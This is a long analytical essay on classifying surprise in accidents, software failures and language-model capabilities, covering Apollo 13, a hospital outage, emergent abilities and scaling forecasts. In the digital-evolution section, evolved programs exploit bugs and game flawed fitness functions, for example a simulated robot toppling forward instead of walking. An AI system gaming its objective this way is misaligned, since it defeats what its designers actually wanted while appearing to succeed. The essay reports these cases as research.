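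Each anaesthetist planned an "envelope" of situations that the people in the operating theatre could control. The same complication may therefore be a potential situation for one team and an unthought-of one for another. Cuvelier and Falzon found that how anaesthetists manage a disturbance depends mainly on whether they have anticipated it, and less on how frequent or complex it is. *Managing unforeseen events in anesthesia*, a study of simulated cases, describes a trade-off between "understanding" and "doing" in unthought-of situations. Anaesthetists who stop to find the cause may delay treatment, but if they treat the patient immediately, they may treat the wrong problem.

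Jean Paries classified threats by what people do not know in a 2012 taxonomy, which he repeats in his review with Somvang. In *ignorance of when*, people understand the phenomenon at least partly but cannot forecast its timing, as with earthquakes. In *ignorance of what*, the phenomenon is not yet part of anyone's understanding of the world, as was once the case with mad cow disease.

*Ignorance of why* lies between these and covers two cases. Sometimes no explanation exists, as with a disease that doctors can recognise but cannot explain. At other times an explanation exists, but nobody connects it with the event because the signals are too weak or someone has misdiagnosed the problem. At Three Mile Island, engineers elsewhere had already explained how the pressurizer could fill while the reactor emptied, but the crew did not have that explanation. More research helps in the first case,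 while the second requires getting existing knowledge to the people who need it.

### The limits of what a system can handle

David Woods, whose work on cockpit automation and on Three Mile Island drew on Lanir, later described surprise in terms of the range of disturbances each system can handle. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), he calls a system brittle if its performance collapses quickly when events push it beyond that range. *Graceful extensibility* is the ability to stretch the range in response to surprise.

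In *Dr. David D. Woods*, an interview with the software magazine Increment, Woods explains that these boundaries move because the world keeps changing. The invented water plant has a tank that holds six hours of water, so the town can do without the pump for five hours but not for eight. If the town grows until it empties the tank in four hours, a five-hour stop becomes a crisis, even though the plant hasn't changed. The supervisor might know everything about pumps and still be surprised, because the tank's size is based on an old belief about how much water people use. Woods calls such events "model surprise" and expects them in any system that lasts long enough.

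Paries and Somvang compare this combination of strength and fragility to a juggler spinning plates. A trained juggler can walk, turn and jump with very little effort. But if one plate starts to wobble, the juggler must make a sudden effort to save it, which draws attention from the others, and they may all fall.

A group at the Naval Postgraduate School in California applied Lanir's two terms to planning for infrastructure such as power and water systems. *Managing Surprise* adds a category below them, *normal variation*, for events within what is generally expected in normal operation, such as an unusually hot summer that climate models already cover. The group keeps Lanir's two kinds of surprise but uses "fundamental" in the wider sense that Wears and Webb gave it. In a second paper, *Surprise Theory*, the group asks which beliefs need correcting in each case.

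These later classifications were meant partly to show the limits of forecasting from data. Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson (2019), in *Rethinking Resilience Analytics*, accept that large-scale data analysis can help infrastructure cope with rare situational surprises if the analysts' models capture them, but it helps much less in a fundamental surprise. Alderson (2019), in *Outmaneuvering Complexity in Worlds of Surprise*, uses Lanir's terms to explain why: people cannot define in advance the issues they must be alert to.

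*Don't Design for Threats, Design for Surprise* illustrates the difference with a lottery. It classifies winning with a ticket you bought as a situational surprise and winning without buying one as a fundamental surprise. The second case is less clear, because someone may have given you a ticket. You would then have to revise your belief about how you came to own a ticket, but you could keep all your beliefs about lotteries.

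### The classifications compared

The table sorts the categories by whether the type of event was already in someone's model and whether a response was ready. Paries and the Naval Postgraduate School define their categories by knowledge rather than preparation, so the placement of those categories is approximate.

| Classification | In the model, response ready | In the model, no response ready | Not in the model | Whose model |
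|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Rasmussen | Familiar; unfamiliar but anticipated | No category | Unanticipated | The operators', then the designers' |
| Westrum | Regular | Irregular | Unexampled | The responding organisation's |
| Epstein | No category | Unexampled (thought too improbable) | Unexampled (never thought of, or a chance combination) | The risk analysts' |
| Cuvelier and Falzon | Potential | No category | Unthought-of | The team's, for one patient |
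| Paries | Ignorance of when | Ignorance of why | Ignorance of what | Not specified |
| Woods | Within the boundary | Beyond the boundary | Beyond the boundary | The one built into the system's capacity |
| Naval Postgraduate School | Normal variation | Situational | Fundamental | The infrastructure managers' |

Most of the disagreement concerns the middle column, events that people had anticipated but were not ready for. Vicente and Rasmussen have no category for them because they treat anticipating an event and building in a response as one step. In practice, designers may foresee an event and decide that a response would cost too much.

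Apollo 13 is a good case for comparing the labels because different parts of the accident fit different ones. In April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded about 56 hours into the flight and damaged the only other tank, so the main spacecraft lost its power supply. The three astronauts moved into the lunar module, which was meant to support two men for about two days, and it kept them alive for most of the way home. After a simulation for an earlier mission, a few flight controllers had already drafted procedures for using the module as a lifeboat. The astronauts built an adapter from a hose, plastic and tape so that the main craft's air filters would work there. Investigators traced the explosion to a ground test in which switches in the tank's heater, built for a lower voltage, had welded shut, and the heat had damaged the insulation on wires inside the tank.

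Under Vicente and Rasmussen's definitions, the accident was an unanticipated event because the spacecraft had no built-in response to losing both tanks, although it was close to their middle category because of the draft procedures. In Westrum's scheme it is irregular and explicitly not unexampled, a term he reserves for worse events. Epstein, however, would probably call it unexampled in his second sense, because the explosion required a mismatched switch, an unusual ground test and damaged wires.

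In Cuvelier and Falzon's classification, the category of the Apollo 13 accident depends on the person. Losing the main craft's power was a potential situation for the controllers who had drafted the lifeboat procedures, while the explosion was an unthought-of one for the controllers at their screens. In Paries's terms, the explosion was the second sort of ignorance of why, because engineers knew what excessive voltage does to a switch but had not connected that knowledge with this tank. Woods's approach gives the least disputable answer, which is that the accident pushed the spacecraft far beyond what its designers had provided for and the people involved managed to extend its capacity.

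Under the Naval Postgraduate School's categories, the classification of the Apollo 13 accident depends on which belief is considered. Engineers knew that a tank could fail, so one failed tank would have been a situational surprise. For anyone who believed that two tanks gave two independent supplies, learning that one explosion could disable both was a fundamental surprise about how the spacecraft worked. Most of these labels are compatible, and they conflict only if the accident has to count as one event that happened to one group of people.

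### Is it a continuum?

Vicente and Rasmussen describe their categories as areas "along a continuum". The French anaesthetists spoke of different levels of unpredictability. If novelty comes in degrees, dividing it into two kinds may seem arbitrary.

Lanir's defenders can point to a real break in the scale. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whom Paries and Somvang cite, list five forms of the unexpected. In four of them, people know what sort of event is coming but are wrong about its direction, timing, duration or size. In the fifth, they have no prior model of the event. Better measurements can correct an error about a quantity, but no measurement helps someone who has not considered the right explanation, as the calculation about the military build-up showed.

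Epstein's curve weakens this reply, because events are often missing from a list because designers thought of them but judged them too unlikely to include. To an operator who later needs a procedure, such an event looks the same as one that nobody thought of. The organisation is better off when designers dropped the event, though, because somebody once understood it and may have left notes.

Beliefs also differ in how much depends on them. The mistaken belief about the hidden pump controller affected one machine at first and then raised doubts about the rest of the site. It seems best to treat damage to a mental model as a matter of degree and to keep Lanir's two terms for the ends of the scale. Many cases lie near one end or the other. For those in between, describing the belief that failed is more useful than labelling the case.

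### Labels given in hindsight

On 3 September 2005, five days after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, Michael Chertoff, the US secretary of homeland security, said that the combination of catastrophes "exceeded the foresight of the planners, and maybe anybody's foresight". Hollnagel compares this statement with a June 2002 series in the local newspaper, the *Times-Picayune*, which warned that a direct hit by a major hurricane was only a matter of time and that the region was growing more vulnerable every day.

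People who label an event afterwards often have a stake in the label. An official who calls an event unforeseeable implies that nobody is to blame. A critic can usually find a precursor in the files, and it will look much clearer than it did among the thousands of reports that led to nothing. The Naval Postgraduate School's examples show that labels can also vary without such a motive. Its page gives "a major hurricane" as a typical situational surprise but lists Hurricanes Irma and Maria as fundamental ones. This difference may be justified, because the two storms struck the US Virgin Islands within a fortnight in 2017, and planners may have believed that they would have time to recover from one before the next. But the page does not identify the belief that the storms proved wrong, so readers cannot check this explanation.

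Lanir's distinction concerns what particular people believed beforehand, which later events cannot change. The newspaper series proves that some journalists in New Orleans foresaw the disaster, but not that federal planners did, so Chertoff could have been right about the planners and wrong about "anybody". This answers the objection in principle, but in practice the evidence is often poor, because few organisations write down what they take for granted, and witnesses questioned after a disaster know how it turned out.

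### Broad and narrow descriptions

Almost anything is foreseeable if the description is vague enough. Hollnagel's example is the *Vasa*, a Swedish warship that sank on its maiden voyage in August 1628. Everyone knew about shipwrecks and dreaded them, but he thinks that people at the time could hardly have imagined one on a maiden voyage in normal sailing conditions. Whether they foresaw the loss therefore depends on which of these descriptions one uses. A description can also be too specific, since nobody has ever foreseen an event in all its details.

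An uncrewed American test in November 1960 has the same ambiguity. A Mercury-Redstone rocket rose a few inches, its engine cut out and it settled back on the pad. The capsule's control system registered the shutdown as the normal end of powered flight and, as planned, jettisoned the escape tower, which was there to pull the capsule clear in an emergency. Engineers had obviously considered engine failure, since they had fitted an escape tower, but apparently not this cause. According to Hollnagel, technicians rebuilt a plug at the base of the rocket after every launch by cutting back the burnt wire. This shortened the cable each time, until the plug came out before the control cables did and left an unintended electrical path.

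One reply is that a description should count only if somebody could have used it to decide what to look for or what to do. "The engine may cut out just after lift-off" would count, even though it leaves out the cause, but "Something will go wrong with the rocket" would not.

A broad description of an event is enough if it comes with a suitable response. The symptom-based procedures of nuclear plants, for instance, work even for causes that nobody has listed. People can therefore be ready for an event whose cause they would never have guessed. Because a single rating for "foreseen" would be misleading in such a case, a classification needs to record separately whether people foresaw the type of event, whether they foresaw its cause, and whether they had a suitable response.

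### A test written in advance

Specifying the expectations before anything happens might address the objections about both hindsight and breadth.

1. The overseers write down the types of event they expect over, say, the next two years. For each type they give the causes they know of and the response they would make. They also record events they considered and dropped as too improbable, and the assumptions they rely on. Operators, designers and managers write separate lists, because their mental models differ.
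2. Somebody outside the group dates the lists and locks them away.
3. After an unexpected event, an investigator writes a plain account of what happened, with no opinion on whether anyone should have seen it coming.
4. At least two judges, working independently, compare the account with each list. They answer four questions. Was the type of event on the list? Was the cause? Was the response, and did it work? Did the event contradict a written assumption?

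If the event's type, cause and response were all on the list, it was at most a situational surprise for the people who wrote the list. If the event contradicted an assumption on which other entries depended, it was a fundamental surprise in the wider sense. If its cause was unlisted but it contradicted nothing in writing, it cannot be classified until someone works out what the overseers must have believed.

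The overseers agree beforehand on a few invented events that would astonish them, and the judges get these mixed in with the real ones. If a list appears to cover the invented events too, its entries are too vague to count as predictions.

The water plant example shows the benefit of coding four answers instead of one. The supervisor's list would have included "transfer pump stops", with a worn breaker as the cause and a restart as the response. It might also have included the assumption that only the control room can command the pump. The judges would find that she had expected this type of event and had a response that worked, but that her list omitted the actual cause and her assumption was false. If they had coded only the first and third questions, on the type of event and the response, they would have recorded a routine stop.

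The weakness is that people rarely write down what seems obvious, so the supervisor might well have left that assumption out. A facilitator can ask the same questions about every entry, such as what else could give this command, or what would have to be true for this response to fail. These questions may well lead the supervisor to discover the controller, which would spoil the test but greatly improve the plant. Managers may also pad a list to protect themselves, though the invented events should partly expose this.

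The judges have to agree with one another for the labels to mean much, and simple percentages flatter them. Suppose two judges code 40 events. They both call 26 situational and both call 6 fundamental, and they split on the other 8, with each judge calling 4 of those fundamental. They agree on 32 of 40, or 80 per cent. But each judge chose "situational" three-quarters of the time, so they would have agreed on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 per cent by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

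(0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47.

A score of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance, so these judges did only moderately well.

It is unclear whether anyone has measured this kind of agreement for Lanir's two labels or for the later schemes. Epstein, Hollnagel and the Naval Postgraduate School give definitions and examples but report no trial in which several people classified the same events. Cuvelier and Falzon counted the anaesthetists' criteria in their planning study but did not report whether a second coder would have counted the same ones. The little evidence available is not encouraging. Shapira, Naon and Bar all know Lanir's terms well, yet they gave the attack of 7 October 2023 three different labels.

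A first trial could use existing records instead of waiting two years for new events. Nuclear regulators already hold dated safety cases that list the accidents a plant should withstand, with their assumed causes and responses, as well as reports of what later went wrong. Judges could compare the safety cases with the reports. This would test only the beliefs that the plant's owners recorded for the regulator, which may differ from those of its operators.

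## Software failures and what organisations learn from them

In *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, Wears and Webb describe how a large teaching hospital lost almost all its computer services for 67 hours. Staff coped well and reviewed the failure openly, but most of the hospital learned a narrower lesson than the IT department did.

### Sixty-seven hours without computers

The outage began shortly before midnight on a Monday, when a network component failed. Staff replaced it, but the system did not restart. Some years earlier, the hospital had abandoned a project called "high availability computing" and left some of its modules in place. Nobody knew they were still there, and they interfered with the restart.

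The IT staff could not correct this at first because a second piece of hardware had failed independently. They found and replaced that too, but the system still would not start. The abandoned project had also changed who had permission to alter the start-up files. Nobody in the IT department had known about this change, and none of them could now correct the files.

The hospital cancelled all elective procedures on Wednesday and Thursday, including 52 major ones, and diverted at least 70 ambulance cases to other hospitals. Ordering laboratory tests and scans and getting the results took four to six hours longer than usual. The direct cost was close to $4 million, not counting lost revenue. As far as anyone knows, no patient came to harm.

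Staff improvised much of their response from things the hospital kept for other purposes. The area has frequent hurricanes, so the hospital had a well-rehearsed emergency command system, which it used to manage the outage. The emergency department needed a way to identify patients without the usual record numbers, and first tried a quick registration method it was about to introduce. But different units used the same data field for different information, and several patients got "lost" in the system. Staff then used the numbers and pre-printed armbands reserved for mass casualties. Finance staff, who could not produce any bills, carried orders and test results around the hospital.

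More conventional measures helped less. Tuesday's operations were well under way before anyone realised the extent of the failure, so it was too late to postpone them. Doctors could have freed beds by sending recovering patients home, but were reluctant to do so while waiting for test results.

### Two explanations of the same outage

The hardware failure was a situational surprise, because the hospital had suffered a similar total failure 13 years earlier and everyone knew that components could fail. Afterwards, each major unit reviewed its own performance, and the command group combined the results into a list of 104 items. Wears and Webb describe these items as local and technically specific, but still useful. Another widespread failure is almost certain to happen eventually, and much of what a ward has to do without computers is the same whatever the cause.

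The file permissions were a fundamental surprise. The IT staff had believed they understood their own systems and that only sabotage could take away their privileged access. The discovery resembles that of the hidden pump controller at the invented water plant, but it arguably also meets Lanir's narrower test, because it contradicted the department's view of its own competence. It also raised the question of what else successive vendors and consultants had left behind. The department reviewed earlier changes, stopped outsiders from making undocumented ones, and required records of who did the work. Its leaders accepted that they should expect further surprises.

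The rest of the hospital mostly kept to the hardware explanation, and so made the fundamental surprise error. That explanation had come first, and the full one took about 36 hours to emerge, more than half the length of the outage. A broken component was also easier for managers without technical training to understand than a file permission. Clinical staff had to concentrate on keeping patients safe, and their success made a deeper inquiry seem less important afterwards.

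Senior leaders had another reason not to look further. Nine months before the outage, the hospital's parent organisation had committed to a new electronic records system from a different vendor, and major parts of it were due to start running nine months after the outage. The old system's hidden faults must have seemed a temporary problem. It was also nobody's job to investigate them, since the hospital had no one responsible for the safety of its IT.

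Wears and Webb found that IT leaders explained what they knew as they learned it, with little blame and no cover-up. This suggests that openness is not enough to spread a lesson if the people who hear it already have a simpler explanation. We cannot tell from one hospital which of the obstacles mattered most.

Senior leaders arguably needed the deeper lesson more than clinical units did. Wears and Webb point out that clinical units have to prepare for an IT failure but have little part in preventing one, so the 104 items may have been most of what they needed. Senior leaders, however, were about to let a vendor install a much larger system over five years, and an earlier installation project had left the hidden modules behind. About three years later, the hospital had virtually forgotten the fundamental part of the surprise.

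### Why engineers' knowledge goes out of date

Companies whose whole business depends on software have surprises similar to those in hospitals, though hospitals might be unusually poor at managing software because many of their systems grew out of billing tools. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* (2017) describes a meeting in New York in March 2017, where about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University compared incidents. Each company presented an incident that could have led to an outage if its engineers had not contained it.

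In one case, engineers wanted to set up a single server for testing. The installation failed because a new application was incompatible with the company's version of Apache, the program that delivers web pages. The engineers changed the instructions for building a server to fetch the newest version of Apache. Chef, an automatic tool that checked for new instructions every ten minutes, then began to install that version on several hundred servers, where it failed to start.

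Chef staggered the updates, so the site slowed gradually while the engineers tried to work out how many more servers it could lose and still run. Some of their monitoring tools depended on Apache and stopped working too. The site kept running because Chef's updates were already failing on a few servers, which kept the old version. The engineers recognised the problem quickly but took several hours to deal with all its effects. They had believed installing one server could not affect the rest.

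The STELLA report attributes such mistakes to how engineers learn about their systems. They cannot see software running, so they infer what it is doing from text and graphs on a screen, much as the water plant's supervisor infers the state of her pumps. Each engineer builds up a different and incomplete picture of the system.

Software also changes much faster than a pump. One site mentioned in the report changed up to twenty times a day. At that rate, an engineer returning from ten working days off would find 200 changes, any of which could have made part of her mental model obsolete. The report summarises the problem as "Woods' Theorem", which holds that as a system grows more complex, any one person's model of it quickly becomes less accurate. Despite the name, this is a generalisation from experience, and the report does not measure how accurate engineers' models are.

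Faults may also lie in the connections between programs. At one company, even simple commands on an important server took minutes to run. The company had installed a program that recorded every command, partly to help with reviews of past incidents. When a separate log-processing program became erratic, the recorder could not write to the log, and each command had to wait until the recorder timed out. Engineers who examined the server found nothing unusual, and they thought of the log program only late in their search.

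Participants at the workshop called such hidden vulnerabilities "dark debt". The better-known "technical debt" is a shortcut that programmers knowingly take and can fix later, whereas dark debt goes unrecognised until it causes trouble. The report therefore argues that there is no specific defence against it, and notes that companies had already used careful design and testing on the systems that failed. These methods therefore miss some faults, but a study of failures cannot show how many they catch.

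The hospital's trouble was only partly dark debt in this sense. Whoever changed the file permissions presumably knew about it then, so a good record could have preserved the knowledge. Better records would help less with an interaction that nobody ever understood, such as the one between the command recorder and the log program.

SNAFUcatchers are inconsistent about how often these surprises are fundamental. They describe real astonishment as rarer than ordinary surprise, but also state that IT anomalies are "frequently fundamental surprises". They may be using the term in both its wider and narrower senses. Engineers at the workshop often reported thinking "I didn't know that it worked this way", which means an event had refuted a belief about the system. Few would have had to change their view of much else. The engineers in the Apache case were wrong about a tool they relied on, but they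 were not locked out of their own system.

### What preparation can do

Resilience is an organisation's ability to keep doing its essential work through expected and unexpected disturbances. Researchers divide it into four activities: monitoring, anticipating, responding and learning. Wears and Webb argue that all four help with a situational surprise, but that only responding and learning are possible in a fundamental surprise, because people cannot watch for or plan for something they cannot conceive of. The table applies the four activities to two of the hospital's problems.

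| Activity | Failed network component | Changed file permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watch for signs that the component is failing | Nobody knows that the permissions need checking |
| Anticipating | Keep a spare and a procedure for fitting it | Nobody plans for this cause, though a plan for working without computers still helps |
| Responding | Replace the component | Adapt people and plans meant for other emergencies |
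| Learning | Stock more spares and improve the procedure | Find out what else earlier projects changed |

The argument is too pessimistic about the first two activities. If the hospital had rehearsed a complete restart once a year, it would probably have discovered both the leftover modules and the permissions, even though nobody suspected either, because the rehearsal would have tested the belief that the IT staff could restart their own system. The rehearsal might also have caused an outage, but at a time the staff had chosen and with all the hardware working. But somebody still has to recognise that a belief is worth testing.

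Preparing to respond can also help when nobody has foreseen the cause. The hospital's hurricane drills had taught people to work under a central command, which helped them during the software outage. Similarly, varied practice helped pilots deal with a fault they had not met before.

Software engineers can often respond quickly to a failure, without diagnosing it, by "rolling back" a recent change to return the system to its earlier version. Sillito and Pope (2024), in *Learning From Lessons Learned*, describe an incident that began at about the same time as a software change. The engineers dismissed the change as irrelevant and left it in place. They later decided that rolling back is usually right, and called this "less a lesson learned than a maxim ignored". Rolling back works best when the harmful change is recent. It would not have helped the hospital, where the change was years old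 and nobody knew about it.

### Planning university classes during COVID-19

Mathematical models are a formal way of anticipating events. In *A Framework for Operations Research Model Use in Resilience to Fundamental Surprise*, Sharkey, Foster and colleagues (2022) studied how Clemson University in South Carolina used operations research during the pandemic, applying mathematical models to decisions such as which class should meet in which room. A model can include a disruption only if someone has described it beforehand as a number, a choice or a rule. Sharkey and colleagues therefore conclude that a model built before an event can cover only situational surprises.

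Suppose, as a simplified example, that a class of 90 students meets on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and a model has to find it a room with at least as many seats as students. If social distancing then cuts the largest room from 90 seats to 30, the model can only output that no room is big enough.

A planner could solve the problem by having each student attend in person on one day a week, but the old model has no way to represent this choice. A new model could use a variable *y*(*s*, *d*), which equals 1 if student *s* attends on day *d* and 0 otherwise. It would then need to satisfy two conditions:

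Σ *y*(*s*, *d*) = 1, summed over the three days, for every student;

Σ *y*(*s*, *d*) ≤ 30, summed over the 90 students, for every day.

Three groups of 30 satisfy both. Users of the old model could not have found this answer no matter how many room sizes they tried, because its designers had assumed that every student attends every class.

Clemson adopted a scheme like this for courses that mixed online and classroom teaching. A team of faculty and graduate students worked on three methods at once. One member tried to find natural groups of students and called the attempt "a disaster". The method that worked was an integer program, which searches for the best combination of whole-number choices, such as the zeros and ones above.

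The university's other adaptations were less inventive. Planners kept the existing process for assigning rooms but replaced the old capacities. For square rooms with movable seats, they divided the floor area in square feet by 36 and added one for the instructor, so a room of 900 square feet could hold 26 people. They also added gyms to the list of classrooms. Some departments put their largest classes entirely online, so planners added a rule that these classes needed no room.

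While supplies were short, staff who distributed hand sanitiser tried to reach as many people as possible. Once they had covered everyone, their objective became maintaining that coverage at the lowest cost. They chose the first locations by judgement, and modellers later helped them adapt a standard model for choosing a limited number of sites, in this case doors, to serve the most people.

The conclusion about models built beforehand is almost true by definition, because if a model already describes an event, somebody has conceived of it. The examples are more informative. The room-assignment process remained useful once planners had corrected its numbers, so an existing model may still handle part of a fundamental surprise. The pandemic also surprised some people more than others. Epidemiologists had long expected one, but they had not warned university registrars that most of the seats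 in a lecture hall might become unusable.

The study relied on interviews with 14 people at one university, and some of the researchers had worked on the models. Sharkey and colleagues analysed Clemson's normal room-assignment process as an operations research model, although it was not one. The university had nearly four months to collect new data on its rooms before the autumn term. The hospital had to start improvising within hours, so new models would have come too late.

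### What happens to a lesson afterwards

Software companies usually review a serious incident in a meeting called a postmortem. According to SNAFUcatchers, it lasts about an hour and concentrates on technical details. Participants seldom discuss staffing, management or the pressure to release new features. After a very costly failure, the meeting may be staged, with people reading out statements that others have vetted. Companies file the results, but few employees consult them. Lessons also become less useful as they cross departmental boundaries, as they did at the hospital.

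Sillito and Pope found 50 lessons in 13 published incident reports from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack. The reports included at least one planned action for 29 of these lessons. For the other 21, a company may have recorded its plans elsewhere or expected engineers to remember the lesson. Planned actions may also not lead to change. One of the seven people they interviewed thought it unreasonable to expect a team to complete everything it planned in a postmortem, because other work competes for its time. Another had seen changes made after one incident cause new incidents.

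Engineers may also have trouble finding the lessons that apply to them. One interviewee thought perhaps one report every two or three weeks was worth his time, but he could not tell which without reading them all. Companies rarely compare incidents, although doing so can reveal a false belief that no single report would show. After several faulty releases, another interviewee had her engineers read all the reports together and list the ways their test environment differed from the live system. This kind of comparison can lead engineers to question the general belief that software which passes its tests will work for customers, whereas reviewing each release separately might lead them only to add another missing test.

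*Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study at a national space research centre, cites earlier research that found similar barriers, including lack of time, difficulty retaining lessons and cultures that discourage open discussion. Organisations can overcome some of these barriers after a bad enough experience. One company in Sillito and Pope's sample put reliability ahead of new features after six related incidents.

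In other cases, a company keeps repairing individual faults without acting on the general lesson. In the winter of 2018, engineers at a large technology company discussed a recent failure over lunch. A change to the system's configuration, or settings, had triggered the failure, which affected millions of users. Their report had summed up the lesson as "configuration is code", which suggests that engineers should treat a change of settings as carefully as a change to the program itself. They disagreed about what this meant in practice, and were frustrated that such changes kept causing incidents even though the company had fixed the specific faults. By the end of lunch, they had begun to design a tool to help the whole company manage configuration changes. One of them sent the design to management, but five years later nobody had started work on it.

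## What could and could not be forecast about language models

The hospital's IT staff and the engineers who used Chef could eventually trace each surprise to something a person had written. Much less of a large language model's behavior can be traced this way. The model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, using millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Developers write the procedure that adjusts these numbers until the model predicts a vast body of text well, but they do not choose the numbers or write instructions for tasks such as adding 345 to 278.

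### Behaviour without a specification

Boeing's manual left out MCAS, but anyone with access to the design could have found the omission. A language model has no design document at that level of detail. A developer may write rules for how its model should behave and train the model to follow them, but only tests show how closely it does. Developers therefore build their mental models by watching what the system does, and they generalise from the inputs they have tried to predict how it will handle others.

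Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) warned in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers may not know most of what a finished model can do, because some abilities appear only when a user happens to supply the right input. Their example is AI Dungeon, a game based on OpenAI's model GPT-3. Its makers had *fine-tuned* GPT-3 (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to play fantasy roles. Players found that they could still get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs, because fine-tuning had left its other abilities in place.

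Researchers had met a similar problem in much smaller programs. In digital evolution, a computer copies candidate programs with random changes and keeps those that score best on a *fitness function*, a measure the researcher chooses. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, about results that surprised the experimenters. They point out that a program with exact instructions can still surprise people, because nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them.

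Some of the anecdotes involve hidden bugs that the evolving programs exploited, and others involve solutions that the researchers had thought impossible or that closely resembled something in nature. In others, the fitness function did not measure what the researcher wanted. Suppose she scores a simulated robot by how far it gets before it falls. She wants it to walk, but a tall robot can also gain distance by toppling forwards. This surprise comes close to Lanir's narrower sense of "fundamental", because she was wrong about what she had asked for.

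According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually treated such results as obstacles. They fixed the bug or changed the experiment, and told the story at conferences. Each fix applied to one experiment, so the general lesson about fitness functions spread mostly by word of mouth. Because the collection includes only the best stories, it cannot show how often digital evolution surprises researchers. It also relies on the experimenters' own reports of surprise, although Lehman and colleagues reasonably think that readers who know the outcome are worse judges of what was surprising.

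### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

Developers can forecast a language model's *loss* very well. Loss is the surprisal of the next token averaged over a large amount of text, so a lower loss means better predictions. It falls steadily as developers increase model size, data and computing power in the right proportions. The relationship is a power law, so if ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by, say, 15 per cent, the next tenfold increase will cut it by about 15 per cent again. Ganguli and colleagues report that such trends hold over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations.

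Particular abilities improve much less regularly with model size than average performance at predicting text. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 per cent right, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compare particular abilities to daily weather, which varies more than seasonal averages do. Addition makes up a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict, so accuracy at addition can change quickly while average performance hardly changes.

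They also thought that predictable average improvement encourages developers to build models with unpredictable abilities. A company that can calculate how much a larger model will improve on average has good reason to pay for it, even though it cannot say what the model will be able to do. This was a known gap in knowledge rather than a false belief, since by 2022 at least some developers expected abilities that they could not name.

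### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. As scale increases, accuracy stays near chance and then rises sharply, so nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from smaller models. The paper lists dozens of examples.

GPT-3's largest version did no better than chance on a test of what a word means in context. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason, and proposed building a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance. Apparently GPT-3 had failed only because it was too small, and the failure had misled its developers into suspecting the design.

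A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the sharp rises come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that successively larger models improve steadily, getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right 50, 70, 90 and 99 per cent of the time, and that errors are independent. If only a completely correct answer counts, the scores are 0.1, 3, 35 and 90 per cent, which looks like a sudden jump. A researcher who had measured accuracy on single digits would have expected this rise.

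Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. They found that loss on six of their tasks improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance, which supports Schaeffer's view. But they also saw sharp rises on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer to be completely right. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer made the stronger claim that the effect exists only because of the choice of metric.

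Later evidence suggests this claim is too strong. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39 per cent). On the others, performance jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. The pattern for a given task could also change with details of the set-up. For example, scores on one test of common sense rose smoothly in one project but rose and fell in another. The data come from two projects, so the 39 per cent figure may not hold elsewhere.

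A newer explanation for sudden jumps in ability is chance. Training starts from random parameter values, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, and those of the same size differed only in their random starting values. On tasks such as adding long numbers, models either learned the task or did not, with few in between. The share that learned it grew gradually with size. Anyone who trained only one model of each size might see a sudden jump between a model that failed and a larger one that succeeded.

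Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They reset parts of it at random 80 times, each time retraining it on data that included 10 per cent multiple-choice questions. Some of the copies never learned to answer in the right format and scored near zero, while the rest scored at or above chance. The two groups still appeared when the researchers used a smooth measure instead of accuracy, so the scoring method does not explain the split.

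Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of abrupt gains in ability. They followed ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability to repeat a sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run. Some of the smallest models never acquired it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The jump coincided with a change in *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version could do most of the task.

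These experiments leave the dispute open because they used models far smaller than commercial ones, since training a large model dozens of times would cost too much. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that smoother measures remove some jumps and leave others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Most likely, scoring explains many of the jumps and chance in training explains some of the rest.

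Both sides are arguing about abilities that somebody had already thought to test. In Paries's terms, developers are mostly ignorant of *when* these abilities will appear. A developer who sees a model suddenly pass an addition test learns at what size it could add, which is a situational surprise. Nobody can plot a curve for an ability that has no test, and Wei and colleagues thought it likely that nobody knows the full range of tasks models can perform.

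### Forecasts that missed the amount

Experts on AI have also made numerical forecasts, which are easier to check than their beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecasts, made in November and December 2025, of the best score that any AI model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030.

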